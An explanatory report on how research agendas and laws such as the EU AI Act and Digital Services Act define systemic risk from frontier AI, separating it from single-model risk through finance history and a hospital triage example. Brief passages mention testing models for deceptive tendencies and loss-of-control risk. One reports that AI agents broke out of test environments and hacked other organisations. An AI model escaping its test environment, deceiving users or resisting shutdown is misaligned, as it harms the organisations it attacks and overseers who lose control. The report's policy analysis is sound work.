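# Systemic risk from frontier AI: how research agendas separate it from risks in individual models

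## Model-level risk and systemic risk

Systemic risk from frontier AI is the risk that a whole sector or social system, such as health care or banking, stops working properly because of how it depends on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the products that companies build on them. Model-level risk is narrower and covers whatever researchers can find and reduce by studying or changing one model, such as a tendency to help users make nerve agents. The two overlap, since a fault in one popular model can cause a wider failure. The main reason to treat systemic risk separately is that a sector can also become fragile by depending on a model that has no fault anyone would think to fix.

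### Model, product, organisation, sector

An AI model is the trained program, which takes an input, such as a description of a patient's symptoms, and produces an output. A company turns the model into a product by adding an interface, standing instructions, connections to other software and limits on use. An organisation such as a hospital buys the product and decides which staff use it, for which patients, and who may overrule it. A sector is the part of society that performs one function, such as all the hospitals, ambulance services and laboratories that together treat the sick.

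Different people control each level. The developer can retrain the model, the vendor can alter the product and the hospital can change its rota, but often nobody runs the sector or even has a list of which hospitals use which model. Accuracy on a set of test cases is a property of the model, but how many patients are harmed also depends on whether a nurse has time to question the model's answer. It depends too on whether patients can be sent to another hospital, which can't be learned from the model because it is a fact about the sector. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports a similar criticism of EU law, which attaches systemic risk to the model although many harms arise only in the application.

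### Testing one model

Researchers usually assess model-level risk with model evaluations, experiments that test a single model for dangerous abilities or tendencies. To test for an ability, such as breaking into computers, testers give the model tasks with checkable solutions and the tools a real attacker would have, then count its successes. They have to try hard to make it succeed, because a low score may only reflect poor prompting. To test for a tendency, such as deceiving users, they construct situations in which deception would help the model finish its task and record how often it deceives. If the developer finds the results unacceptable, it can train the model further, add filters, limit access to vetted customers or withhold the model. Testers then repeat the experiment on the changed model.

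Banks have done something similar for longer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) starts from the guidance on models that US bank supervisors issued in 2011. (Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own name.) The guidance assumes that every model has flaws and that the bank will bear the consequences. The bank therefore appoints reviewers with the competence to find flaws, a reason to look for them and the authority to get them fixed. It examines a model more closely when more depends on its output, and keeps checking after launch because conditions change from those reflected in the model's data. Supervisors add stress tests, including reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's failure and work back to the conditions that would produce it. These checks are much more demanding than a one-off exam, but they cover only one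 firm and its reliance on a model. A bank could follow the guidance fully without learning that all its competitors had bought the same model.

Model tests also have limits in assessing model-level risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is about alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. It argues that general guarantees of such behaviour across the conditions of real use may be unattainable, and that at large scale even rare failures add up. A service that gives a hundred million answers a day, with one error per million, makes a hundred errors a day. These errors matter a great deal to the people affected, but they remain a model-level risk unless they occur together or affect something on which others depend.

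### Payment systems, banks and the 2008 crisis

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and much of its early history concerns settling payments. When two banks trade currencies, one may pay before it receives the other currency. In 1974 a medium-sized German bank, Bankhaus Herstatt, failed, and the losses fell mainly on banks that had currency trades with it. By the late 1980s banks were proposing to reduce such exposures by netting. If bank A owes bank B 100 million and B owes A 90 million, A pays B 10 million to settle both debts. In multilateral netting, each member settles a single balance with a central body.

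Central bankers saw the appeal of netting but worried about its risks. In a first study, the Angell report (1989), experts at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, named systemic risks as a particular concern. A committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy followed with the BIS's *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), usually known as the Lamfalussy report. Hacker and colleagues date the entry of systemic risk into policy from this second report. The committee defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution's failure, or its inability to pay when due, will lead to the failure of others. It found that netting could cut the value and number of payments by 80 per cent or more in some cases, and could reduce what members stood to lose. But it warned that multilateral netting could also "shift and concentrate risks". If members share losses,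 a bank can lose money when another bank collapses, even if the two have never traded, and a central body that stands behind every trade is exposed to every member. Netting could therefore give the arrangement as a whole a new way to fail, even though each bank had a sound reason to join.

*What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) later gave one of the most cited definitions. It contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its parts, and treats most of the parts moving together as the sign of a systemic breakdown. Kaufman and Scott found writers using the term in three ways. Some mean a big shock that hits the whole economy at once. Others mean contagion, in which one bank's default bankrupts the next. Others mean a common exposure, in which one bank takes a loss and depositors also pull their money out of banks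 with similar holdings.

Kaufman and Scott's evidence on chain reactions among banks is relevant to applying the idea of systemic risk to AI. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent to it. The government protected all creditors, which prevented a chain reaction. Congressional staff calculated that, without this protection, 27 banks would have become insolvent at a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the real figure, and none at a loss of ten cents. When trouble did spread among US banks, it affected almost exclusively those with the same or similar exposures. This evidence predates 2008 and concerns banks that had limited their exposure to one another, so it does not show that chain reactions are harmless. It does suggest that common exposure deserves at least as much suspicion.

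Meanwhile, supervisors still looked mostly at individual banks. In the speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000), then head of the BIS, disputed the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". Crockett argued that keeping every bank sound may be more than stability requires, since the occasional failure of one bank is not the problem, and may also not be enough, since prudent banks can do damage together. A bank protects itself by tightening its lending in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and their existing loans go bad. Crockett called the concern with single institutions micro-prudential and the concern with the whole system macro-prudential, and wanted more of the latter.

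After the crisis of 2008, that became official policy. An expert group under Jacques de Larosière recommended a body to watch over the financial system as a whole, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created one, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). According to the ESRB, the reform was needed because supervision had concentrated on the soundness of particular elements and failed to prevent excessive risks from building up across the system. The regulation's criteria for an institution's importance include its size, its links with others and whether anyone else could provide the same service if it failed. The last criterion depends on the rest of the system, so an inspector may not be able to assess it by examining the institution alone.

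### Systemic and systematic

Systemic risk is often confused with systematic risk. The running head of Kaufman and Scott's article, for example, misprints their title as "What Is Systematic Risk?" Hansen (2014), in *Challenges in Identifying and Measuring Systemic Risk*, distinguishes the two. Systematic risk is risk that investors cannot avoid by diversifying. A fire at one factory matters little to someone who owns shares in a hundred companies, but a recession hurts nearly all of them, and buying shares in a hundred more would not help. Investors expect a higher return for bearing such risk, and economists have well-developed models of it. Systemic risk concerns breakdown or major dysfunction, and Hansen complains that the term has become a "grab bag" of scenarios whose common element is that they justify intervention.

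Systematic risk and systemic risk can each occur without the other. A recession may cut the value of every share while the stock exchange keeps working. A software fault at a market's only clearing house is not systematic, because it is specific to that clearing house, yet it could stop the market. With AI, the two risks will often occur together. Nagaraj and Lee make this part of their thesis, arguing that organisations that use one model share its errors, that adding more such organisations does not dilute those errors, and that the shared errors can bring down the system. Not every shared error is that serious. If a thousand law firms use a model that misplaces commas, the fault is systematic, but the legal system will keep working.

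### An accurate model in forty hospitals

Suppose a region has forty hospitals, each seeing 100 urgent patients a week. At first each hospital uses its own triage method, and together they miss 6 per cent of urgent cases. Then all forty buy a triage product that runs on one model. The model did well in its evaluation, and in an ordinary week it misses only 2 per cent. In one week of the year, a new infection arrives with symptoms that the test cases did not include. With separate methods, some hospitals would have missed it while others caught it and warned the rest, for an overall miss rate of perhaps 10 per cent. The shared model makes the same mistake at every hospital and misses 40 per cent.

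| Urgent cases missed (invented figures) | Forty separate methods | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary week | 240 | 80 |
| In the week of the new infection | 400 | 1,600 |
| In the whole year | 12,640 | 5,680 |

Over the year the model more than halves the number of missed patients. If total harm depended only on that number, a region would serve its people badly by refusing the product. The argument that the sector is fragile depends on 1,600 missed patients in one week being much worse than 1,600 spread over the year, which is probably true in a health service. The patients come back sicker within the same few days and need the same intensive-care beds and ambulances, and no hospital can divert them to a neighbour, because the neighbour is overloaded too. The hospitals can't find the error by comparing results, since all forty agree. If they have moved their triage nurses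 to other work, they also can't quickly go back to nurse triage.

If anyone had foreseen the infection, better test cases would have included it, and retraining the model would have been the right remedy. But the forty hospitals would still depend on one model, and would still lack the nurses, when the next unforeseen illness came.

Nagaraj and Lee work through a similar case, with parameters chosen for illustration rather than estimated from data. In their version, the triage assistants do not corrupt one another, so contagion is mild, and the danger is an update or a change in the patient population that degrades all of them at once. They write that "fleet size is not a safety margin". When hard cases multiply, the doctors who could overrule the assistants run out of time. They also note that the comparison with banking fails in one respect, because a bank's capital can cover its financial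 losses but no reserve can make up for a patient's death. Spare beds and nurses who still know how to do triage are perhaps the nearest equivalent, though they only limit the harm.

It is debatable how new these risks are. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the ESRB's scientific committee, warn that a flaw in a widely used model, or a corrupt data update, could make many financial institutions fail together, and that traditional stress tests based on what banks owe one another would not capture this well. They add that such uniformity long predates AI. Four companies already supply more than half of the market for financial risk-management systems, and risk managers all learned the same theory from the same textbooks. On this account, AI may worsen existing herding among financial institutions, and researchers need to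 show how much it does so.

### Why research programmes separated the two

A model evaluation doesn't measure how many organisations have adopted the model, how well they could manage without it, or what happens when its outputs interact with those of other models. Research programmes began to treat systemic risk separately because they lacked these measurements. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) acknowledged that the institute had so far studied how models themselves could cause harm, but that the risk also depends on the systems and infrastructure around them. Later work extends the point to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little human supervision. *Institutional AI* (2026) holds that many failures arise from the way agents interact, even when each agent is aligned, and that beyond a certain point correcting individual agents no longer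 restores the whole system. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes further and describes frontier risks as already evolving from isolated problems into systemic ones. It is still much harder to estimate how likely a breakdown is than to describe how it could happen because, as Nagaraj and Lee observe, an entire history may contain only one fleet-wide event, or none. It is easier to find out which hospitals run on which model and how long each could work without it, but this information is in purchasing contracts and staff rotas, which people who test models have had little reason to examine.

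## Choosing a definition of systemic risk

A research agenda's definition of systemic risk largely determines which projects it can fund. In the EU's AI Act, the term covers dangers that come with the abilities of the most advanced models. In the EU's Digital Services Act, it covers the effects of very large platforms. The International AI Safety Report uses it for harm from widespread deployment, and some legal scholars define it by the character of the harm. An agenda can adopt any of these definitions.

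### The most advanced models

The AI Act's definition has the most legal force. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, includes the wording of Article 3(65) in *Article 51*, its online copy of the Act's classification rule. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

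Under Article 51, a model falls under the systemic-risk rules if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. A chip doing 10¹⁵ of these a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total. The Commission can change the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model should be exempt. The threshold measures only the computation used in training, so it doesn't show how many hospitals use the model.

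Which risks qualify depends largely on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show can have three meanings. If it applies to a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose risks in the same categories. If it applies to the level of risk, a risk qualifies when the most advanced models make it significantly greater than lesser models do. On the broadest reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one that older models share, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broadest reading but conclude that the law as it stands supports the one based on the level of risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

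Comparing levels of risk between models can give odd results. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally likely to mark down job applicants from a minority, and half the employers in a country use the new one. The new model is no worse per application, so its risk counts as systemic only if the level of risk includes how many employers use the model. A model can also stop being classed as a systemic risk when better models appear, even though its users and faults have not changed.

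The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025, gives developers a way to comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The part on systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four risks that signatories must always consider:

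- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

All four start from something one model can do, so most of the work they require is at the model level, regardless of its legal label.

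Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. The Code's examples include risks to critical sectors, and its list of possible sources of risk includes the number of a model's business users and its interactions with other AI systems. Signatories could therefore identify shared dependence on one model as a systemic risk, but only if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code treats that condition as essential, and wide reach and chain reactions only as contributing characteristics.

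The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to cover only some models, such as sparing small firms, but object to including that limit in the definition of the risk. Their objection is even stronger for a research funder, because its grants put no burden on small firms.

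The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, orders to reduce risks, fines, and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

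The first formal cases may be close. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. The Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. Both cases concern what particular agents did, and they could be judged very serious without knowing how many banks or hospitals depend on the two companies.

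### The reach of a platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lists systemic risks but does not define the term. According to Hacker and colleagues, the list applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and effects on civic debate, elections and public security. They must also assess effects on public health, minors, gender-based violence, and physical and mental well-being. As part of this, they must examine their own designs, especially the recommender systems that choose what each user sees.

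Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it does not confine these risks to the newest technology or to effects on the market. A crude model inside a very large platform can matter as much as an advanced one. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened a DSA investigation of the platform X over its AI tool, Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material had appeared on the platform. The AI Act's systemic-risk rules are a poor fit for such images, because image generators well behind the frontier can produce them. The EU had to amend the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to ban the systems concerned.

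The DSA also has a large gap, because it covers AI only where a very large platform or search engine has built it in. It does not cover a triage model that hospitals run through their own software. The law also leaves unclear which system is at risk. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues ask whether a company should assess the whole platform, the recommender, the advertising system or the wider digital world. Despite this uncertainty, a research programme on elections and social media could start from the DSA's list of risks, but the list would be of little use to a programme on electricity supply.

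When a very large platform builds in a model, the AI Act presumes that the platform's work under the DSA also meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless a significant risk emerges that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption can work only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. A recommender may spread a chatbot's false answer from one person to millions, and testing the model alone or reviewing the platform without its AI would not measure that spread.

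### Widespread use

More than a hundred experts write the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence that governments started after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The 2025 report defined systemic risks as "broader societal risks associated with AI deployment, beyond the capabilities of individual models". It noted that the AI Act uses the term differently. The difference is large, since the Act makes those capabilities the core of its definition.

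The 2025 edition covered six systemic risks: disruption of labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had covered the same subjects and warned that market concentration could lead to simultaneous failures in fields such as finance and health care. Of the six, market concentration is the risk a banking supervisor would most readily recognise as systemic. Copyright infringement, by contrast, may harm many authors while publishing as a whole continues to function.

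The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers only two systemic risks, those to labour markets and to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The definition has hardly changed and still refers to widespread deployment across society and the economy, but the scope of the whole report has narrowed to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed it because uncertainty is high at the frontier, which makes rigorous analysis especially valuable, and because a narrower report complements other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

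The new edition covers fewer risks because the work is divided between reports, so its shorter list isn't evidence that the other risks have shrunk. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects left out. Market concentration isn't in the footnote, but it no longer has a section, although a chapter on resilience deals with preparing society for shocks from AI. The narrower scope is awkward because whether many organisations could fail together depends on how they use a model, which need not be the newest.

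A risk can also be on the list without being systemic in the sense used in banking. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Weaker demand is bad for early-career writers, but the labour market as a whole is still working.

An agenda can also combine widespread use with the older idea of a sector's breakdown. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes a precedent, a 2003 report in which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined systemic risks as those affecting society's critical systems, such as health, transport and telecommunications. Carey also explains that a banking crisis grows out of the links among financial institutions, whereas much of the risk from AI comes from the way models interact with society. AI researchers have to specify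 which system they are worried about, which bankers rarely had to do.

### Criteria and catalogues

Hacker and colleagues draw on definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems to propose criteria that could apply to any sector. One is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. Another is collective harm, which exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals, as when people stop trusting courts. They also include irreversibility, as well as complexity, which means that connections let a failure spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

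They also distinguish four levels at which a risk can arise. At the single-model level, many organisations adopt one model and share its faults. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together, for instance because developers trained them on similar data. Model-platform risks arise when a platform amplifies what a model produces, as with Grok on X. Model-institution risks arise inside bodies such as police forces, where a system trained on biased records can repeatedly direct officers to the same districts. The levels are probably more useful to a funder than the criteria, because they indicate what data a project would need. For example, purchasing records would help at the single-model level, while the multi-model level would require comparing different models' errors.

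The criteria have no cut-offs, so two reviewers could apply them in good faith and disagree. Hacker and colleagues apply the criteria to discrimination, hallucination (a model's production of false or misleading statements) and environmental damage, and find that all three qualify as systemic risks. They exclude isolated cases, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children. That exclusion is sensible but easy to make, and the framework still needs testing on large harms that should not qualify as systemic.

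*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) was an earlier attempt to record how academics were using the term. Uuk and colleagues searched three databases and kept 86 of the 1,781 documents they found. From these they drew 50 sources of systemic risk and 13 categories, including democracy, discrimination, warfare, loss of control and harm to animals. They adopted the AI Act's definition because they expected the Act, as the first comprehensive AI law, to set a global precedent, and they acknowledged that this definition differs from usage in finance.

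The taxonomy is best read as a record of the field up to about mid-2024. Uuk and colleagues did not assess how plausible the risks were, and their search terms included "extinction risk" and "societal impact", so the result was bound to be broad. The governance category covers the difficulty of regulating AI, which looks more like a reason other harms go unchecked than a harm in itself. A programme can use the 13 categories to check for risks it has overlooked, but they are not evidence that there are 13 systemic risks.

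### Four harms under six definitions

Four cases show how the definitions differ. In the first, an attacker uses a model to help make and release a pathogen. In the second, employers and lenders across a country use models that give lower ratings to the same groups of people. In the third, popular models produce large numbers of plausible falsehoods. In the fourth, a model that hospitals, banks and call centres all rely on goes down for three days. Some of the entries below are judgements that a lawyer could dispute.

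| Definition | Biological attack | Discrimination at scale | Mass hallucination | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, a named risk | Arguable; not a named risk | Doubtful, because newer models err less | Doubtful, because the harm depends on use |
| Digital Services Act | Only if a very large platform helps to spread dangerous material | Yes, on a very large platform | Yes, if a very large platform spreads falsehoods about elections or individuals | Generally no |
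| International AI Safety Report | No, it comes under malicious use | Fits the wording, but on neither edition's list | No, it comes under malfunctions | Yes in 2025; fits the 2026 wording but has no section |
| Hacker and colleagues | Meets most criteria but fits no level well | Yes | Yes, once it damages trust in information generally | Yes, at the single-model level, though often reversible |
| Uuk and colleagues | Yes, under warfare | Yes, under discrimination | Yes, under information | No category of its own |
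| Breakdown of a sector | No, the source is one model's ability | Only if the sector stops doing its job | Only if, say, courts can no longer rely on evidence | Yes, if users have no fallback |

The AI Act's definition covers the biological attack but fits the outage poorly, and the reverse is true of a definition based on the breakdown of a sector. Two funders using different definitions could therefore each announce a programme on systemic risk from AI and have no project in common.

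The outage resembles harms mentioned in one of the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. These include disruption of critical sectors and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. But a model may go offline because a data centre has lost power, which has nothing to do with how capable the model is. To fit the outage within the Act's definition, a lawyer would have to argue that people depend more heavily on the most advanced models because those models are more capable. That may be true, but it is a claim about users that researchers would need to check.

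Hacker and colleagues use a similar argument to bring discrimination under the Act. Some of the research they review finds less explicit bias in larger models, while other work finds more implicit bias, so they rely partly on the wider use of advanced models. Hallucination is harder to bring under the Act. In one study they cite, the rate fell from 40 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 29 per cent with GPT-4. Both models are old, but if each generation makes fewer such errors, the risk is hardly specific to the latest one. Their narrow argument for including it is that a better model may make its remaining errors more convincing, so people are more likely to act on them.

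### How loose the term can be

Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as something they will know when they see it, which gives regulators and researchers little practical guidance. Hansen made much the same complaint about finance. Carey is more concerned with who defines the term. Under the AI Act, a model either has systemic risk or does not, and companies decide much of what that means in practice. For example, under the Code, developers write and justify their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. Carey also finds a gap in the Act's coverage between models and products, because many of the products in which harm arises are not on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

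Carey finds the Act's definition too vague, while Hacker and colleagues find it too narrow. Both can be right, because the definition covers almost any large effect on society, but only if it comes from the most advanced models. Research on shared dependence needs a definition that is more specific about the harm and includes a wider range of sources.

There is a reasonable case for defining systemic risk broadly in a field this young, because no one has a long record of breakdowns caused by AI from which to derive a strict definition. Carey quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that the dangers of nuclear power systems had not yet had time to appear, and suggests that the same may be true of AI. The Grok investigation is also modest evidence for a broad definition. The Commission could open it in January 2026 under the DSA's open-ended list, whereas the amendment banning such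 image generators passed in July and the ban took effect in December. The comparison is imperfect, because a ban is a stronger measure than an investigation and should take longer.

Disciplines also differ in what they can detect. Hacker and colleagues cite Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who describe a "convergence problem" in which computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers may each use sound methods and still reach incompatible accounts of the systemic risks. A research agenda that adopted one discipline's account too early would leave out the others.

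A vague definition does less harm in a funding agenda than in a law. A company facing a fine of 3 per cent of its turnover needs to know in advance what the law covers, while an applicant who misreads an agenda loses a few weeks. The greater danger for a funder comes when it selects projects. Teams that evaluate single models already have test sets, staff and publications. Under a loose definition, they can present their next evaluation as work on systemic risk, and they will often seem safer to fund than a team that has yet to persuade forty hospitals to open their contracts. An agenda can therefore be broad about the sectors, causes and methods it will consider, but it should be strict about what has to fail before a risk counts as systemic.

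### Choosing a definition and stating exclusions

The definition should depend on who will use the results. Research meant to help developers comply with the AI Act should use the Act's definition, with all its restrictions, and research for platform regulators should start from the DSA's list of systemic risks. A funder worried about hospitals, banks or power grids needs a definition based on the breakdown of a sector. If one programme has to serve two of these audiences, it is better to use two terms than to broaden one to cover both meanings.

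The definition should name the system, its function and what failure would look like. A reviewer could use "hospitals in the region can't treat urgent patients in time" to reject work that doesn't fit, whereas "AI could destabilise society" is too vague to exclude anything. Limits on which models the programme will study, such as a compute threshold or a minimum number of users, belong in a separate sentence. Otherwise, a model that falls below the threshold next year will seem to have stopped being dangerous.

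Before publishing the definition, the funder should test it on cases it ought to exclude, and could start with the four harms in the table. If the definition covers all four, it is too broad to guide spending. The funder should also check that it includes the case that prompted the programme, because otherwise it is too narrow or addresses a different question.

A definition should also state clearly what it excludes. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) define these risks as environmental harms that arise mainly from AI's integration into society and the economy, "rather than its direct resource use". Their definition therefore covers AI that makes oil extraction cheaper but not the electricity that a data centre consumes, which they describe in a separate chapter as background. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, count AI's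 energy and water use as systemic. Readers can compare the two works without confusion because Schön and colleagues state their exclusion explicitly.

A good exclusion also includes a reason and, where possible, the name of someone else who does the work. Bengio and colleagues provide both when they point to the UN panel, but readers have to compare the contents of the two editions to discover that the section on market concentration is gone. It also helps to exclude a type of study rather than a whole subject. For example, a programme that won't fund tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen may still have reason to fund research on how laboratories would handle an outbreak if their shared AI system failed.

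Finally, an agenda should mention any difference from the AI Act's usage, since many readers will assume the legal meaning, and set a date for revision. The chairs of the Code's drafting suggested a review about every two years, which seems slow for AI but realistic for a grants programme. An imaginary health funder might write:

> We fund research on how urgent care in this country could fail because hospitals, laboratories and ambulance services depend on the same AI models. We call this systemic risk, although the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. We do not fund tests of what a single model can do, because the national AI institute already pays for them. We fund studies of errors at one hospital only if they also examine how those errors would affect others. We do not cover AI's electricity use, because the energy ministry has its own programme. We will revise this definition in two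 years.

Under this wording, a team could apply for funding to find out how many hospitals would repeat a triage model's mistakes in the same week, but not to measure the model's accuracy.

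## Testing whether a harm lies in the model or in its use across society

A funder that has chosen a definition still has to decide where particular harms belong, and applicants will disagree about it. People who test models tend to find a fault in the model, while people who study hospitals or courts tend to find one in the hospital or the court. Four questions, asked in order, can settle many of these disagreements:

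1. Would the harm remain if every model behaved exactly as intended?
2. Does the harm need many users or many models?
3. Could one developer remove it?
4. If no single developer could, who could?

If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, the risk clearly lies in the model. Nobody intended the answer, the harm requires only one patient, and the developer can retrain the model. If a model that every hospital in a region uses goes down for three days, the risk lies almost as clearly in its use across society. The model has given no bad answers, and the damage to the region's health service depends on many hospitals having bought it. The developer can make outages rarer, but only the hospitals and the health ministry can keep spare nurses on the wards for when they happen.

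Most harms give mixed answers, partly because the questions are easy to misread. In the first question, "intended" can refer to what the developers specified or to what they wanted the model to achieve. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped to decide which US patients should get extra care. It used patients' medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It followed its specification but failed to do what its developers wanted. The test should go by the developers' purpose, because otherwise any harm from a badly specified model would seem to come from society. It should ignore a criminal user's intentions, or a model that helped to plan a bombing would count as behaving as intended.

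The second question is whether the harm could occur with only one user, regardless of how large it might become with millions. Bad advice on drug doses harms more people when more people ask for it, but it would harm each of them even if nobody else asked.

On the third question, a developer hasn't removed a harm if its customers can get the same thing from a rival. A developer may also choose not to remove a harm that it could. The talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* gives two reasons: safety is expensive, and it is a common good, so developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it. Such a harm still lies in the model, although the most useful research on it may concern the developer's incentives.

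### Misuse, accident and structure

The third question has a precedent in an argument about how to classify AI risks. In the 2010s analysts usually divided them into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus on one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a structural perspective for risks that "would basically be left unchanged even after a change in one agent's behavior". They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, rather than what set the avalanche off.

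Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one prominent account helped turn a crisis into a general war. The railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, though historians still dispute how much they mattered. An AI counterpart would be software that makes it easier to track missile submarines. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system is involved in the fighting. This can happen with only two states, so a harm that no single developer can remove does not always require many users.

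Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Uber could have prevented this crash by leaving the brake on. But other companies would also face pressure to take such risks, and Uber could not remove that pressure from the whole industry. It therefore helps to ask the third question about both the incident and incidents of that kind.

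Someone can still be to blame for a harm that lies outside the model. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Uber faced competitive pressure, but people there also chose to switch off a brake.

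### Seven risks to democratic institutions

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) sorts a set of societal harms by the extent to which better-aligned models would reduce them, which is close to the first question. It calls these harms sociopolitical risks and defines them as risks to collective self-determination, "a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems" and to act on them through accountable institutions. Such self-determination requires that citizens can form and revise beliefs without systematic distortion, and that institutions register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results.

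Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop with three stages. People make demands through votes, comments, lawsuits and protests; institutions process these demands; and institutions then report their decisions in a form that people can understand and challenge. AI can damage any stage or weaken the connections between stages. The table lists the seven failure modes they identify and how they relate each one to alignment. The last column is this report's own application of the third question, and some of its entries are open to dispute.

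| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment | Could one developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who rely on similar models frame public questions in the same few ways | Caused by alignment methods | Only in part, since rivals train their models similarly |
| Belief reinforcement | A personalised assistant hardens what each user already believes | Caused by alignment methods | Largely, for its own users |
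| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more submissions than they can read | Independent | No |
| Epistemic flood | People can make plausible content faster than anyone can check it | Independent | No, apart from the most blatant fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct or contest a decision | Worsened by alignment's limits | In part, by making the model's explanations more reliable |
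| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Caused by alignment methods | In part, by letting buyers change the defaults |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens' work and cooperation less, so they have less reason to listen | Independent | No |

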